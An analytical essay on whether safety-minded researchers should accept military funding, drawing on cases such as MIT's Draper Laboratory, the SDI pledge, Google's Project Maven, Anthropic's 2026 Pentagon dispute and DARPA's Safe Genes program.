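That year, antiwar students and faculty began protesting the laboratory's work on Poseidon, a missile that would carry several warheads. They asked MIT to halt all research on tactical and strategic weapons. Howard Johnson, MIT's president, refused and appointed a review panel. Its members agreed that Poseidon no longer belonged in a university laboratory because it had moved beyond basic research, but they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Time reported that most members thought these could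 speed up civilian travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky expected them to be useful mainly for putting down insurgencies.

In the fall of 1969 MIT's executive committee ruled out new obligations to design weapons intended for operational use, but MIT could still do research with defense applications. MIT was therefore refusing a stage of work rather than a funder. Vaiana later made a similar distinction in defending AICRAFT, separating basic research from the budget categories closer to a weapon. After a trial year, Johnson announced that Lincoln Laboratory could meet the new standard but that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, could not. MIT made the Draper laboratory a separate division with its own board in 1970 and an independent nonprofit on July 1, 1973.

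The missile work continued with the same engineers. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), reports that the laboratory transferred every government contract from MIT to the new corporation. A senior Pentagon official who considered the laboratory important to the military helped arrange the transfer. In 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, the Navy gave it overall responsibility for guiding the Navy's next missile, Trident I. For two years, MIT therefore housed the kind of project it had decided not to take on. The Navy deployed Trident I in October 1979.

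MIT's refusal did cause one delay. A campus committee had to review the laboratory's research proposals, and it held up the one for Trident I because it doubted the project met the new standard. The delay can't have lasted much more than a year or so, since MIT adopted the standard in late 1969 and the Navy awarded the work in 1971. The missile then took another eight years to build and test, and there is no sign that the Navy got it later because of the review.

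The same team continued the work after the laboratory separated from MIT, so the replacement was no less careful, but the supervision changed. While the laboratory belonged to MIT, a university committee could question its projects. Morgan and colleagues list easier decisions, "without the involvement of the Institute hierarchy", among the benefits of independence. The laboratory could also charge a fee on its contracts and build up reserves.

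Some of the strongest critics of the missile work had opposed the separation. In *Chomsky on War Research at MIT*, Chomsky recalls that the left wanted to keep the laboratories tied to the campus, and that moving them away was the right-wing position, which won. The laboratory's history also records that many student activists wanted to stop or redirect the military research, not move it elsewhere. They lost their main way to do so when MIT separated from the laboratory.

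Draper Laboratory also kept ties to MIT after the break. Wiltshire found in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that a third of the board listed in the laboratory's 1979 annual report had ties to MIT, and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. The annual report described guidance for strategic systems as the laboratory's main activity.

MIT's refusal therefore had close to no counterfactual effect on the missile, because its engineers wanted to continue and did so for the same sponsor under a new employer. This differs from the usual argument, in which a rival takes the money. A safety-minded researcher who declines a DARPA grant removes the team itself, which MIT never did. MIT's case is closer to that of a university that bans DARPA money against the wishes of its professors, who might then do the same research somewhere else.

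### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge

The scientists who refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defense, withheld their own labor from the program. By May 1986, 3,700 university faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to take the program's money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). Physics Today gave the same totals and added that the signers included majorities in 59 physics research departments, as the organizers defined them.

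The program's officials answered that they had plenty of other people. A spokesman, Colonel Leon DeLorme, said that researchers had sent the program's university division 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals in early 1986, and that it could fund only 10% of them. If all of the roughly 300 winning teams had withdrawn, the division could have replaced them from the 2,700 or so remaining proposals. This is close to the case in the supply-and-demand formula where *d* is zero and one refusal removes no research from the program.

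James Ionson, the program's chief scientist, said that the pledge would have no impact "whatsoever" because the vast majority of signers worked in fields the program didn't need. If he was right, the program had few refusers to replace, so the pledge is a poor test of how well it could have replaced them. The number of physicists who signed casts doubt on his claim, though many of them may have worked on nothing close to missile defense.

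Both men were defending their program, and neither said anything about quality. A scientist can submit several proposals, and some of the 2,700 were presumably weak. But Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell physics graduate student and one of the people behind the pledge, did not really dispute the numbers. She expected the pledge to have an effect but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it."

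### How a company's contract differs from a grant

Google and Anthropic left better records of their refusals than the scientists did, but their contracts differed greatly from research grants. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, more than 130 times the cap on an AI Forge award. Cabinet members and rival companies notice a contract that large, but nobody above the program manager's office may ever hear about a declined grant of $1.5 million.

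The companies also refused in public, under pressure from their own employees, politicians and the press, so officials had to show that they could manage without the companies. A program manager who loses one of ten university teams does not have to show this.

The most important difference between the company cases and research grants is that the military was buying products and services that already existed or that several companies could supply. A customer can replace one AI model with another that does roughly the same job, but a research grant funds work that nobody has done yet, and a second team might run different experiments. The company cases therefore probably make replacement look easier than it would be for an unusual safety project. They probably also exaggerate how strongly the government would react to a refusal.

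### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees objected. In June 2018 the company told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes the dispute as a damaging internal fight.

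Google kept working until the contract ran out, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to make other arrangements. Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied some of it. Maven grew well beyond drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many kinds of intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for it worth up to $480 million. Google's exit may have slowed the project at first, but it did not stop Maven from becoming one of the military's main AI systems.

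Here the replacement, Palantir, does seem to have had fewer scruples, at least by the standards of the Google employees who protested. A few days after deciding to leave Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, and surveillance tools that violate international norms. Palantir had no such policy and has long argued that technology companies ought to arm their country. That is little evidence of how careful Palantir was, and no public comparison shows whether its version of Maven made more mistakes than Google's would have.

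In February 2025, Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them. By early 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had contracts to supply AI models to the military, according to Fortune (2026).

The protest may have had a longer-lasting effect outside the written policy. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions, Axios reported that the companies might still fear a revolt by their engineers like the one over Maven.

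### What Anthropic refused

By then Maven was running on Claude. Anthropic had signed its contract in the summer of 2025, and Claude was for a time the only AI model the Pentagon had authorized for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was willing to do almost any other military work, so its refusal was much narrower than MIT's or Google's.

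Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Fortune (2026) reported that he worried about data that is harmless in small pieces, because an AI model can combine location records, browsing histories and social contacts into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. The last talks broke down over surveillance. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk commercial data on American citizens. Anthropic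 offered a narrower arrangement, in which the National Security Agency could use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law.

The Pentagon's case was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had become alarmed after a US raid on Venezuela in January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called this a routine question. Michael told Fortune that he imagined a safeguard blocking the software during the next operation and putting soldiers at risk. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued more broadly that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military behaves.

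Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours accepted that a government might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer conditions. But in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), he also noted that the existing contract did not let Anthropic suddenly cut the military off, even if the company strongly objected to what the military was doing.

### Did OpenAI accept what Anthropic would not?

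OpenAI announced its own agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The replacement was almost immediate, as the counterfactual argument predicts, but it is much less clear that OpenAI was less careful than Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses that the company does not permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, which the Pentagon had just rejected. OpenAI also wrote that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work. Its models would run in the cloud, its cleared staff would be involved, and it would keep control of its safety systems. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

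Critics doubted that the limits would hold. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the public had no proof. Outsiders cannot observe how the military uses a model on a classified network. Even with the full contract, they would have to know how officials interpret words such as "surveillance", and the talks with Anthropic had collapsed over that kind of question.

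If OpenAI's limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI win them. The Pentagon had just lost its only supplier for classified work and presumably needed another quickly, which would have given OpenAI more bargaining power. Wiblin noted that the Pentagon accepted conditions for ending the contract from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic, although he also described the terms offered to OpenAI and xAI as looser overall. Pressure from employees may have helped too. Workers at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Amodei's position and warning that the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused.

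If the limits do not hold, the Pentagon got roughly what it wanted from another company a day after Anthropic refused. Someone who looks only at how quickly the money went to another recipient would judge this the same as if the limits held, though for Amodei's purposes the two outcomes are nearly opposite.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Signing a new contract was much faster than moving the work. Before the deadline, an official had admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

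President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing it from military systems, which put the deadline in early September. The military kept using Anthropic's Claude in the meantime. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites reports that Claude was in use during US operations against Iran.

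On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, says the removal ran past its deadline because so many systems had Claude built into them. It adds that the Pentagon had meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, xAI and Google. Google, which had walked away from Maven eight years earlier, was thus among the companies gaining military business because another company had refused.

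These seven months are the best available measure of how long a determined agency takes to replace a supplier it depends on. Claude was still running for much of that time, so they don't measure a gap in the work. The move resulted from both the refusal and the government's decision to remove Anthropic's products, which Anthropic wanted to keep supplying under the old terms.

There is little independent evidence on whether the new models are as good. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, but he had led the campaign against Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That official mostly blamed the government's setup, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is weak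 evidence about the models' quality.

The dispute also made the next refusal easier for the Pentagon to work around. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of Anthropic, and he wanted several from now on. Anthropic had unusual bargaining power because no other company was cleared for the same work. A company that objects to the terms in 2027 will be one of three or four suppliers, and the military will be able to move its work to the others.

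### The punishment

On March 3, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in military systems a "significant supply chain risk", though the government could have simply ended the contract. According to Wiblin, the government had previously applied this label only to foreign adversaries. The label keeps defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued under two different laws over its designation as a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude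 to stop it from doing authorized national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the military was no longer using Claude, and the designation that the appeals court had upheld was still in force.

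A professor who declines a grant is very unlikely to face anything similar. Anthropic was already inside the military's systems, and the majority's reasoning depended on the fear that the company might interfere with them. But a researcher who accepts an award, becomes hard to replace and then objects to how the agency uses the results would be a little closer to Anthropic's position. The earlier comparison of accepting and declining leaves out retaliation, which could outweigh all the other factors for a company with large government sales.

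### Speed, terms and later policy

| | MIT | Missile defense pledge | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they refused | New work on operational weapons | Any money from the program | Renewal of a contract | "Any lawful use" terms |
| Who did the work | The same laboratory, outside MIT | Other applicants | Palantir and others | OpenAI, xAI and Google |
| Speed of replacement | No gap | Ten proposals for every one funded | About nine months' notice | One day for a new contract, seven months for the systems |
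| Change in terms | Less university oversight | None that officials mentioned | No equivalent of Google's limits | Similar limits on paper, possibly weaker in practice |
| Later policy | MIT kept out of missile design but lost its say over the laboratory | Officials expected no effect | Google banned AI weapons work, then dropped the ban | The Pentagon uses several suppliers |

The speed of replacement in these cases supports the claim that refusal does not stop the work. All four sponsors had alternatives. Even the slowest replacement took only months, and the work continued in the meantime. But these projects were priorities of the Navy, the Pentagon or the president, and had large budgets. An AI Forge project on corrupted training files has no comparable senior backing, and the program manager might fund another topic instead.

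The terms changed more than the simple argument allows, and in different directions. MIT's refusal removed a layer of oversight without changing the team. Google's refusal handed the work to a company with fewer stated limits, which is the outcome the LessWrong commenter feared. The agreement that followed Anthropic's refusal has limits that look much like the ones the Pentagon had rejected. Predicting these outcomes would have required knowing how badly the sponsor needed a supplier and what that supplier would insist on, as well as who the replacement would be.

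Later policy changes are the hardest effects to attribute to a refusal, because so much else happened in the same years. Google dropped its ban during a wider move by technology companies toward defense work. The Pentagon would probably have wanted more than one AI supplier anyway, since the leading model can change within months. The refusals clearly did change the refusers' own position. MIT lost its say over the missile laboratory, and Anthropic lost its say over how the military uses AI on its classified networks.

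All of these cases became known because somebody made them public. Most researchers who turn down military money do so with a short email, or never apply. Nobody then writes about whether a runner-up did similar research, which would support the counterfactual argument, or the program manager dropped the topic, which would count against it. These omissions may not cancel out, because a replacement team eventually publishes papers or delivers a product that someone could find, while an experiment that nobody ran leaves nothing to find. The public record therefore probably makes refused work look more certain to continue than it is, especially for small and unusual projects.

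## Can taking the money change what a defense program funds?

A researcher who accepts a grant may be able to influence what the program funds next. The comparison of accepting and declining represented the value of this influence as *I*, which was zero in both invented cases. A realistic value depends on when outsiders can affect a program and how much of that influence requires taking the money.

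### When can an outsider change a program?

At DARPA, a researcher's earliest chance to influence a program comes while it is still one manager's idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA's managers create new programs and can end projects early, although senior officials have to agree. Their counterparts at the National Science Foundation generally inherit programs and follow the rankings of review panels. DARPA has about 100 program managers, who look for ideas at workshops and conferences. Agencies also publish requests for information to ask outsiders what is technically possible. A safety researcher who convinces one manager that a problem matters could affect how DARPA spends tens of millions of dollars.

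The next chance comes when the manager drafts the announcement. In its guide for staff, DARPA (2023) suggests publishing a draft before the Proposers Day, a meeting where the manager explains the goals and possible applicants discuss how to reach them. Applicants can comment on the draft and keep talking to the manager until proposals arrive. A manager who wants no contact needs a waiver from the deputy director. If the manager tells one applicant something beyond the published announcement, everyone else must hear it too, and a correction will probably require a formal amendment. An applicant who asks a good question about who will test the results could therefore change the announcement for every team.

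The guide also lists questions for managers to consider while drafting. The last is whether the program raises ethical, legal or societal concerns, and it follows questions about security clearances, export controls and how DARPA will choose which teams continue. This last question comes with no instructions for a manager who answers yes. DARPA has gone further in neuroscience, where it required managers to bring in an independent ethics panel at the start.

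Anyone can raise a concern at these early stages, including a researcher who would never accept an award. Later chances to influence the program are mostly limited to people who want the money. Someone who applies to a technical office as a whole can propose a problem that nobody at DARPA had thought of. Once a project is running, the team may find that a milestone measures the wrong thing, which gives the manager a reason to change it.

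The manager who funded a team may have left by the time DARPA designs a follow-on program, which is when the team might expect to have the most influence. Managers usually serve three to five years, about as long as a typical project, and DARPA estimates that a quarter of them leave each year. A team that has spent four years earning one manager's trust may have to start again with a successor, whom DARPA hired partly for their new ideas. A researcher could also become a manager, since DARPA recruits them from universities. That is probably the most direct way to change what DARPA funds, and it doesn't require a grant.

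### Kevin Esvelt and Safe Genes

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took DARPA money to make his own field safer. He had helped develop gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half. A gene drive released in a few mosquitoes could spread through most of the species. That might rid a region of malaria, but an accidental release from a laboratory could alter wild populations around the world.

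Esvelt wanted safeguards, research done in the open, and gene drives that stop by themselves. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper that set out safety guidelines and described how to reverse a gene drive in yeast. Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing* (2016) reports that DARPA did not fund that work. In June 2016, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*, his lab suggested scattering a drive's components throughout the genome. This design, called a daisy drive, is a chain in which each element helps the next one spread. The first element has no helper, so half the offspring in each generation do not inherit it. Once it is gone, the second element has no helper either, and so on until the drive stops.

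DARPA announced its Safe Genes program three months later, and the call for proposals matched much of what Esvelt wanted. In *Safe Genes* (2016), DARPA refused to consider any gene drive proposal that did not include building controls for the drive and either a countermeasure or a way to remove the altered genes from a population. It ruled out any release into the environment, planned to consult outside experts in bioethics, and referred applicants to published advice on laboratory safety that Esvelt had helped to write. He praised DARPA for funding "safety first".

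It is hard to say how much of this was due to Esvelt. DARPA had co-funded a National Academies report on gene drives, which it cited in the call, and other scientists were urging caution too. But whatever influence Esvelt had on the call came from work DARPA had not paid for, so he would have had it even if he had refused the grant.

In July 2017, DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017) named seven winning teams, which would share $65 million over four years. Esvelt accepted the money, and his team would test daisy drives in worms and then adapt them to as many as three species of mosquito. He told Scientific American, in *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives*, that "no one else is offering us large amounts of money". Foundations had spent tens of millions of dollars on gene drives, but only on particular projects and institutions. He also thought that if people worried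 about reckless scientists, it was better to employ those scientists under strict rules.

The terms became more open between the call and the awards. DARPA had expected teams to need its permission before publishing results, but Scientific American reported that the winners had to disclose their planned experiments to the public. MIT Media Lab's *Daisy drive*, written by Esvelt's team, links openness to the public's right to a say in research that could affect it. The team published its ideas and intended experiments in advance, along with the full statement of work from its DARPA contract. It also promised not to build any self-sustaining drive that could spread in the wild. The public documents don't show whether the team negotiated this openness or DARPA had intended it from the start. Either way, a researcher with an offer should ask about publication before signing, because the terms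 may differ from those in the announcement.

DARPA also paid for research on the ethics of the technology. *Interdisciplinary development of a standardized introduction to gene drives for lay audiences* describes a Safe Genes team in California that included social scientists with expertise in psychology, sociology and public health.

Critics worried more about who was paying than about the rules. Safe Genes made DARPA the world's largest government funder of gene-drive research. Todd Kuiken, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, welcomed the money but feared it would make people suspicious of gene drives in countries that distrust the US military, including some that could benefit from them. Esvelt shared that concern. In a statement quoted in Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives*, Jim Thomas of ETC Group, which monitors new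 technologies, objected that the military now "primarily funded and structured" the field.

Andrea Crisanti, another researcher on the program, answered that DARPA had never asked his team to consider a harmful application, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *DARPA invests $100 million in gene-altering technology* (2017). His answer is consistent with Thomas's point, because a field can depend on military money even if the military asks only for defensive work. The dependence would matter if DARPA's wishes changed. Esvelt, at least, kept speaking freely after winning his award. Within months he warned publicly that current gene drives were too powerful for conservation, while DARPA was paying another team to develop gene drives against invasive mice.

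Esvelt and DARPA wanted much the same safeguards for different reasons. Program manager Renee Wegrzyn compared the safeguards to a car's brakes, which let you drive fast because you can stop. DARPA similarly hopes that AI Forge will speed up the adoption of AI. Safe Genes shows that a military sponsor will accept strict safety requirements when it thinks they will make a technology usable, but it gives little reason to think that a grantee could persuade DARPA not to develop the technology.

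### Objecting from outside

Anthropologists tried to change a defense program without taking its money. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the Minerva Research Initiative, which would pay university social scientists to study subjects such as the Chinese military and the roots of terrorism. The American Anthropological Association asked the government to route the money through civilian agencies, including the National Science Foundation, which had more experience in reviewing social science. The Defense Department partly agreed. It arranged for the foundation to run a joint competition but also kept its own.

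That changed who reviewed some of the proposals, but the department still chose the topics in its own competition. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found that Minerva's later calls put requests for better quantitative methods at the top of the list in many years. Anthropologists rely more on long periods of fieldwork. By 2022 the officials who wrote the calls conceded that quantitative work might not be "grounded and ethnographically representative". This matches anthropologists' concerns, but it came 14 years after the association's request, and no evidence links the two.

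Other objections have had mixed results. In 2003, members of Congress and civil liberties groups attacked Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search a vast database for signs of terrorism, and Congress restricted its funding. In 2018, a group of scientists and lawyers warned in *Science* that Insect Allies, a DARPA program to alter crops using insects and plant viruses, could produce a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that DARPA defended the program by saying it would test the insects only in secure greenhouses. The critics of Total Information Awareness probably did better because some of them controlled DARPA's budget.

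### What happens when applicants choose the topic?

A sponsor can also let applicants suggest what it needs. The Air Force tried this in 2018 in its part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which pays small firms for applied research. Its usual competitions specified the product, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the new open competitions, a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might use.

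Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many won. This let the economists compare firms on either side of the cutoff, much as Jacob and Lefgren did with medical researchers. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The economists followed them until early 2023.

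| Outcome after winning an open award | Increase in probability | Increase relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | 12 percentage points | 178% |
| At least one patent | 8.9 percentage points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | 7 percentage points | 194% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though it paid about $150,000, three times as much as an open one. It did make a firm more likely to win further small awards from the same program. Policymakers regard such repeat wins as a sign that firms are relying on the program for income instead of producing anything the military uses.

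The open competitions attracted somewhat different firms, but that doesn't seem to explain the results. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to the conventional competitions. And when the Air Force described a conventional topic less specifically, winning an award on that topic did increase patenting. Howell and colleagues suggest that openness works because firms can show officials technologies the officials didn't know about, or didn't know they could use.

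This is the best evidence that recipients of defense money can change what the military buys, but the changes may not be ones a safety-minded researcher wants. Anduril, the weapons company, won its first US government contract in an open competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new kind of drone aircraft. Rorvig would be unlikely to count that as a success. The study also covers small firms with products to sell, and the military may be less receptive to a professor who wants it to test its systems more thoroughly.

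### Does basic research stay basic?

Widder and colleagues argue against expecting much influence over what a program funds, because defense agencies enlist researchers in military aims even when the money is for basic research. They searched 7,187 documents from Defense Department funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023 and closely read a selection, including calls from the MURI program and the Vannevar Bush fellowship.

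The 2024 call for the fellowship invited "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but also required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. One of its aims was to train students for the defense workforce. In another call, the Army sought research on laser sensing that could help aim artillery. These calls suggest that the basic-research label, on which Vaiana's defense of AICRAFT rested, is a poor guide to what the sponsor hopes to do with the results.

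Widder and colleagues also describe what they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a technology's progress, admit that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix it. In 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls prohibited proposals that used it. After about 2020, they increasingly treated AI as inevitable while still listing many of the same faults.

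This history is uncomfortable for safety researchers. As long as officials considered deep learning too fragile, they had a reason not to put it in weapons, and research that makes it more robust removes that reason. The same is true of alignment research. The military may well have a strong incentive to pay for it, as AICRAFT's defenders argued, but if the research succeeds, the military can field the AI.

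Researchers as a group also changed what the military funded, since new techniques appeared in the calls soon after academics took them up. But they mainly changed the methods, and the calls kept returning to military uses. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* therefore describes "mutual enlistment" and not only officials steering academics.

An important limit of the study is that its evidence comes from calls for proposals, not from the research that followed, and its authors present their readings as indicative. A team might add a sentence about the battlefield to its proposal and then do the same research it would have done anyway. Widder and colleagues doubt that the sentence is harmless, because applicants who want to win have to start thinking about problems as the department does. Myers's finding about the winners of targeted medical grants gives their view some support.

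### What has AICRAFT led to?

AE Studio told applicants that AICRAFT could lead to large government investment in alignment. It planned to notify the six winners by late April 2026. Vaiana has since offered six more government-funded sprints and announced the next phase of AI Forge. No public account seems to link any of the first six pilots to a later DARPA award or to a change in a program's goals.

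Someone in government was willing to pay for a second round of sprints, but at the same small scale. Six sprints of 60 hours each come to 360 hours of engineering, or about nine weeks of one engineer's time. AI Forge is much larger, but its timing alone is not enough evidence that AICRAFT led to it. A program of that size takes a long time to prepare, so DARPA had probably started planning it before the first sprint produced any results.

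The Air Force's open competitions show that a trial can grow quickly. They began in May 2018, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with a small-business research program to hold them. But the Air Force was running its own trial, made many awards, and had the support of senior officials who had been trying since 2015 to attract new firms. AICRAFT, by contrast, is a contractor's project. When a reader asked who would decide whether to expand it, AE Studio replied that it was evaluating the proposals itself, but did not say who at DARPA would decide on expansion.

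A new DARPA program that funds an idea first tested in a sprint would be better evidence for AE Studio's claim, as would a manager's statement that the pilots changed their plans. A general increase in government spending on AI safety would be weaker evidence, since officials have many other reasons to worry about AI.

### When is influence likely?

A researcher is most likely to change a program when the manager hasn't yet fixed its goals and the change helps the sponsor get something it already wants. Esvelt's safeguards met both conditions. Many AI safety proposals could meet the second, because unreliable systems are a problem for the military too. A proposal to slow deployment usually won't, so its supporters may do better with members of Congress, as the critics of Total Information Awareness did.

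It also helps if the manager has time left in the job and few other people can offer the same expertise. An agency that could easily replace the researcher has little reason to listen to their objections. A researcher who makes the counterfactual argument, that refusal would achieve nothing because another team is waiting, therefore can't also assume that accepting would bring a great deal of influence.

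Before signing, a researcher can ask for written terms, such as the right to publish failures, an outside test of the results or a limit on what the team will build. These are more valuable than an informal promise of future influence because they would still apply under a new manager, and the promise might not.

Even a small chance of influence can matter if the program is large. In case B of the earlier invented examples, the project did more harm than good, and accepting was worse than declining by 3. Suppose the next round will fund 15 projects, and the researcher's advice would improve each by 2, for a total of 30. Accepting then breaks even if it raises the chance of that improvement by 10 percentage points. If a replacement team was certain to take the money, accepting was worse by only 0.8, so an increase of about 2.7 points would be enough.

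The increase has to be measured against what the researcher could achieve without the grant. If a researcher has a 12% chance of changing the next round with funding and an 8% chance by commenting from outside, accepting adds only 4 points. That is worth 1.2, which justifies accepting when a replacement is certain but not in the original case B.

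## What does a public refusal signal, and does anyone respond?

Refusing a grant can affect people outside the program. *S*, the value of the signal, represents this effect in the comparison of accepting and declining. If colleagues or officials respond, the refusal can change what happens even when another team takes the money and does identical work.

### What makes a refusal informative?

In economics, a signal is an act that lets others infer something they can't observe directly, such as how strongly a researcher objects to military AI. For the signal to work, people have to see the act, and someone who doesn't mean it has to lose more by doing it. Suppose a reputation for principle is worth 5 to anyone who has one. If a sincere objector loses 3 by refusing a grant and everyone else loses 8, only sincere objectors will refuse, so observers can believe them. If everyone loses 1, people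 with no objection will refuse too, and observers can't tell who is sincere.

Researchers also decline grants because they are busy or have better offers. As an invented example, suppose 20% of the researchers in a field strongly object to military work, and everyone gets an offer:

| | Well-funded professor | Junior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objectors who refuse | 60% | 10% |
| Share of others who refuse | 30% | 0.5% |
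| Chance that someone who refuses is an objector | 33% | 83% |
| Chance that someone who accepts is an objector | 12.5% | 18% |

When a professor can easily do without the money, refusing it is only weak evidence of an objection. A junior researcher who refuses is probably sincere, but few can afford to. Most junior researchers who object accept the money anyway, so their acceptance is very weak evidence that they don't object.

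Professors can make their refusals more convincing by giving up something they would miss, or by publicly promising never to take military money. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argues that a pledge is more credible when whoever made it would lose something by breaking it.

A private refusal reaches one program manager, who may not be able to tell whether the researcher objected to the work or was too busy. The mathematician John Baez once quit a DARPA subcontract for reasons that the departure alone would not have revealed. Baez explained them in the comments on Tom Leinster's *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”* (2020). The project had begun with rescuing sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race, but its focus later changed to "combat search and rescue". That made Baez uncomfortable, though perhaps the main reason for quitting was frustration with the project's rushed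 pace.

### Benjamin Kuipers's testimony

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has tried to leave no such doubt. DARPA funded his postdoctoral year in the late 1970s, when he was studying how a robot could build a map of its surroundings. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, Kuipers then realized that his only prospective sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles. He resolved never to take military money again, and had to switch his research to AI in medicine.

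Kuipers refuses even harmless military projects. He told Trinity News that his refusal is a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". He accepts that military agencies fund some virtuous research, but thinks that taking money for it would blur the message. Signaling theory supports him, because a person who turns down even unobjectionable grants gives up funding that someone avoiding only bad projects would keep. His reason for refusing also holds against the counterfactual argument, because a testimony can reach its audience even if another lab takes every grant he declines.

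He also had a more practical reason, which he described in The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*. He had watched colleagues start on unobjectionable projects. At the first renewal, the program officer asked them to use a military example in the proposal. At the next, the agency wanted a real military application, and eventually they were visiting commanders to promote their work. A public rule against all military money protects a researcher from this drift, partly because other people would notice an exception.

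Few researchers seem to have followed Kuipers. When The Village Voice looked for others in 2003, it found the neuroscientist Steve Potter and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh. The physicist Steven Weinberg remembered many people refusing during the Vietnam War but knew of nobody who still did. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, knew of no one who refused all Defense Department money. Kuipers had by then refused it for more than 20 years, so even a refusal meant as testimony had not reached an expert on the subject.

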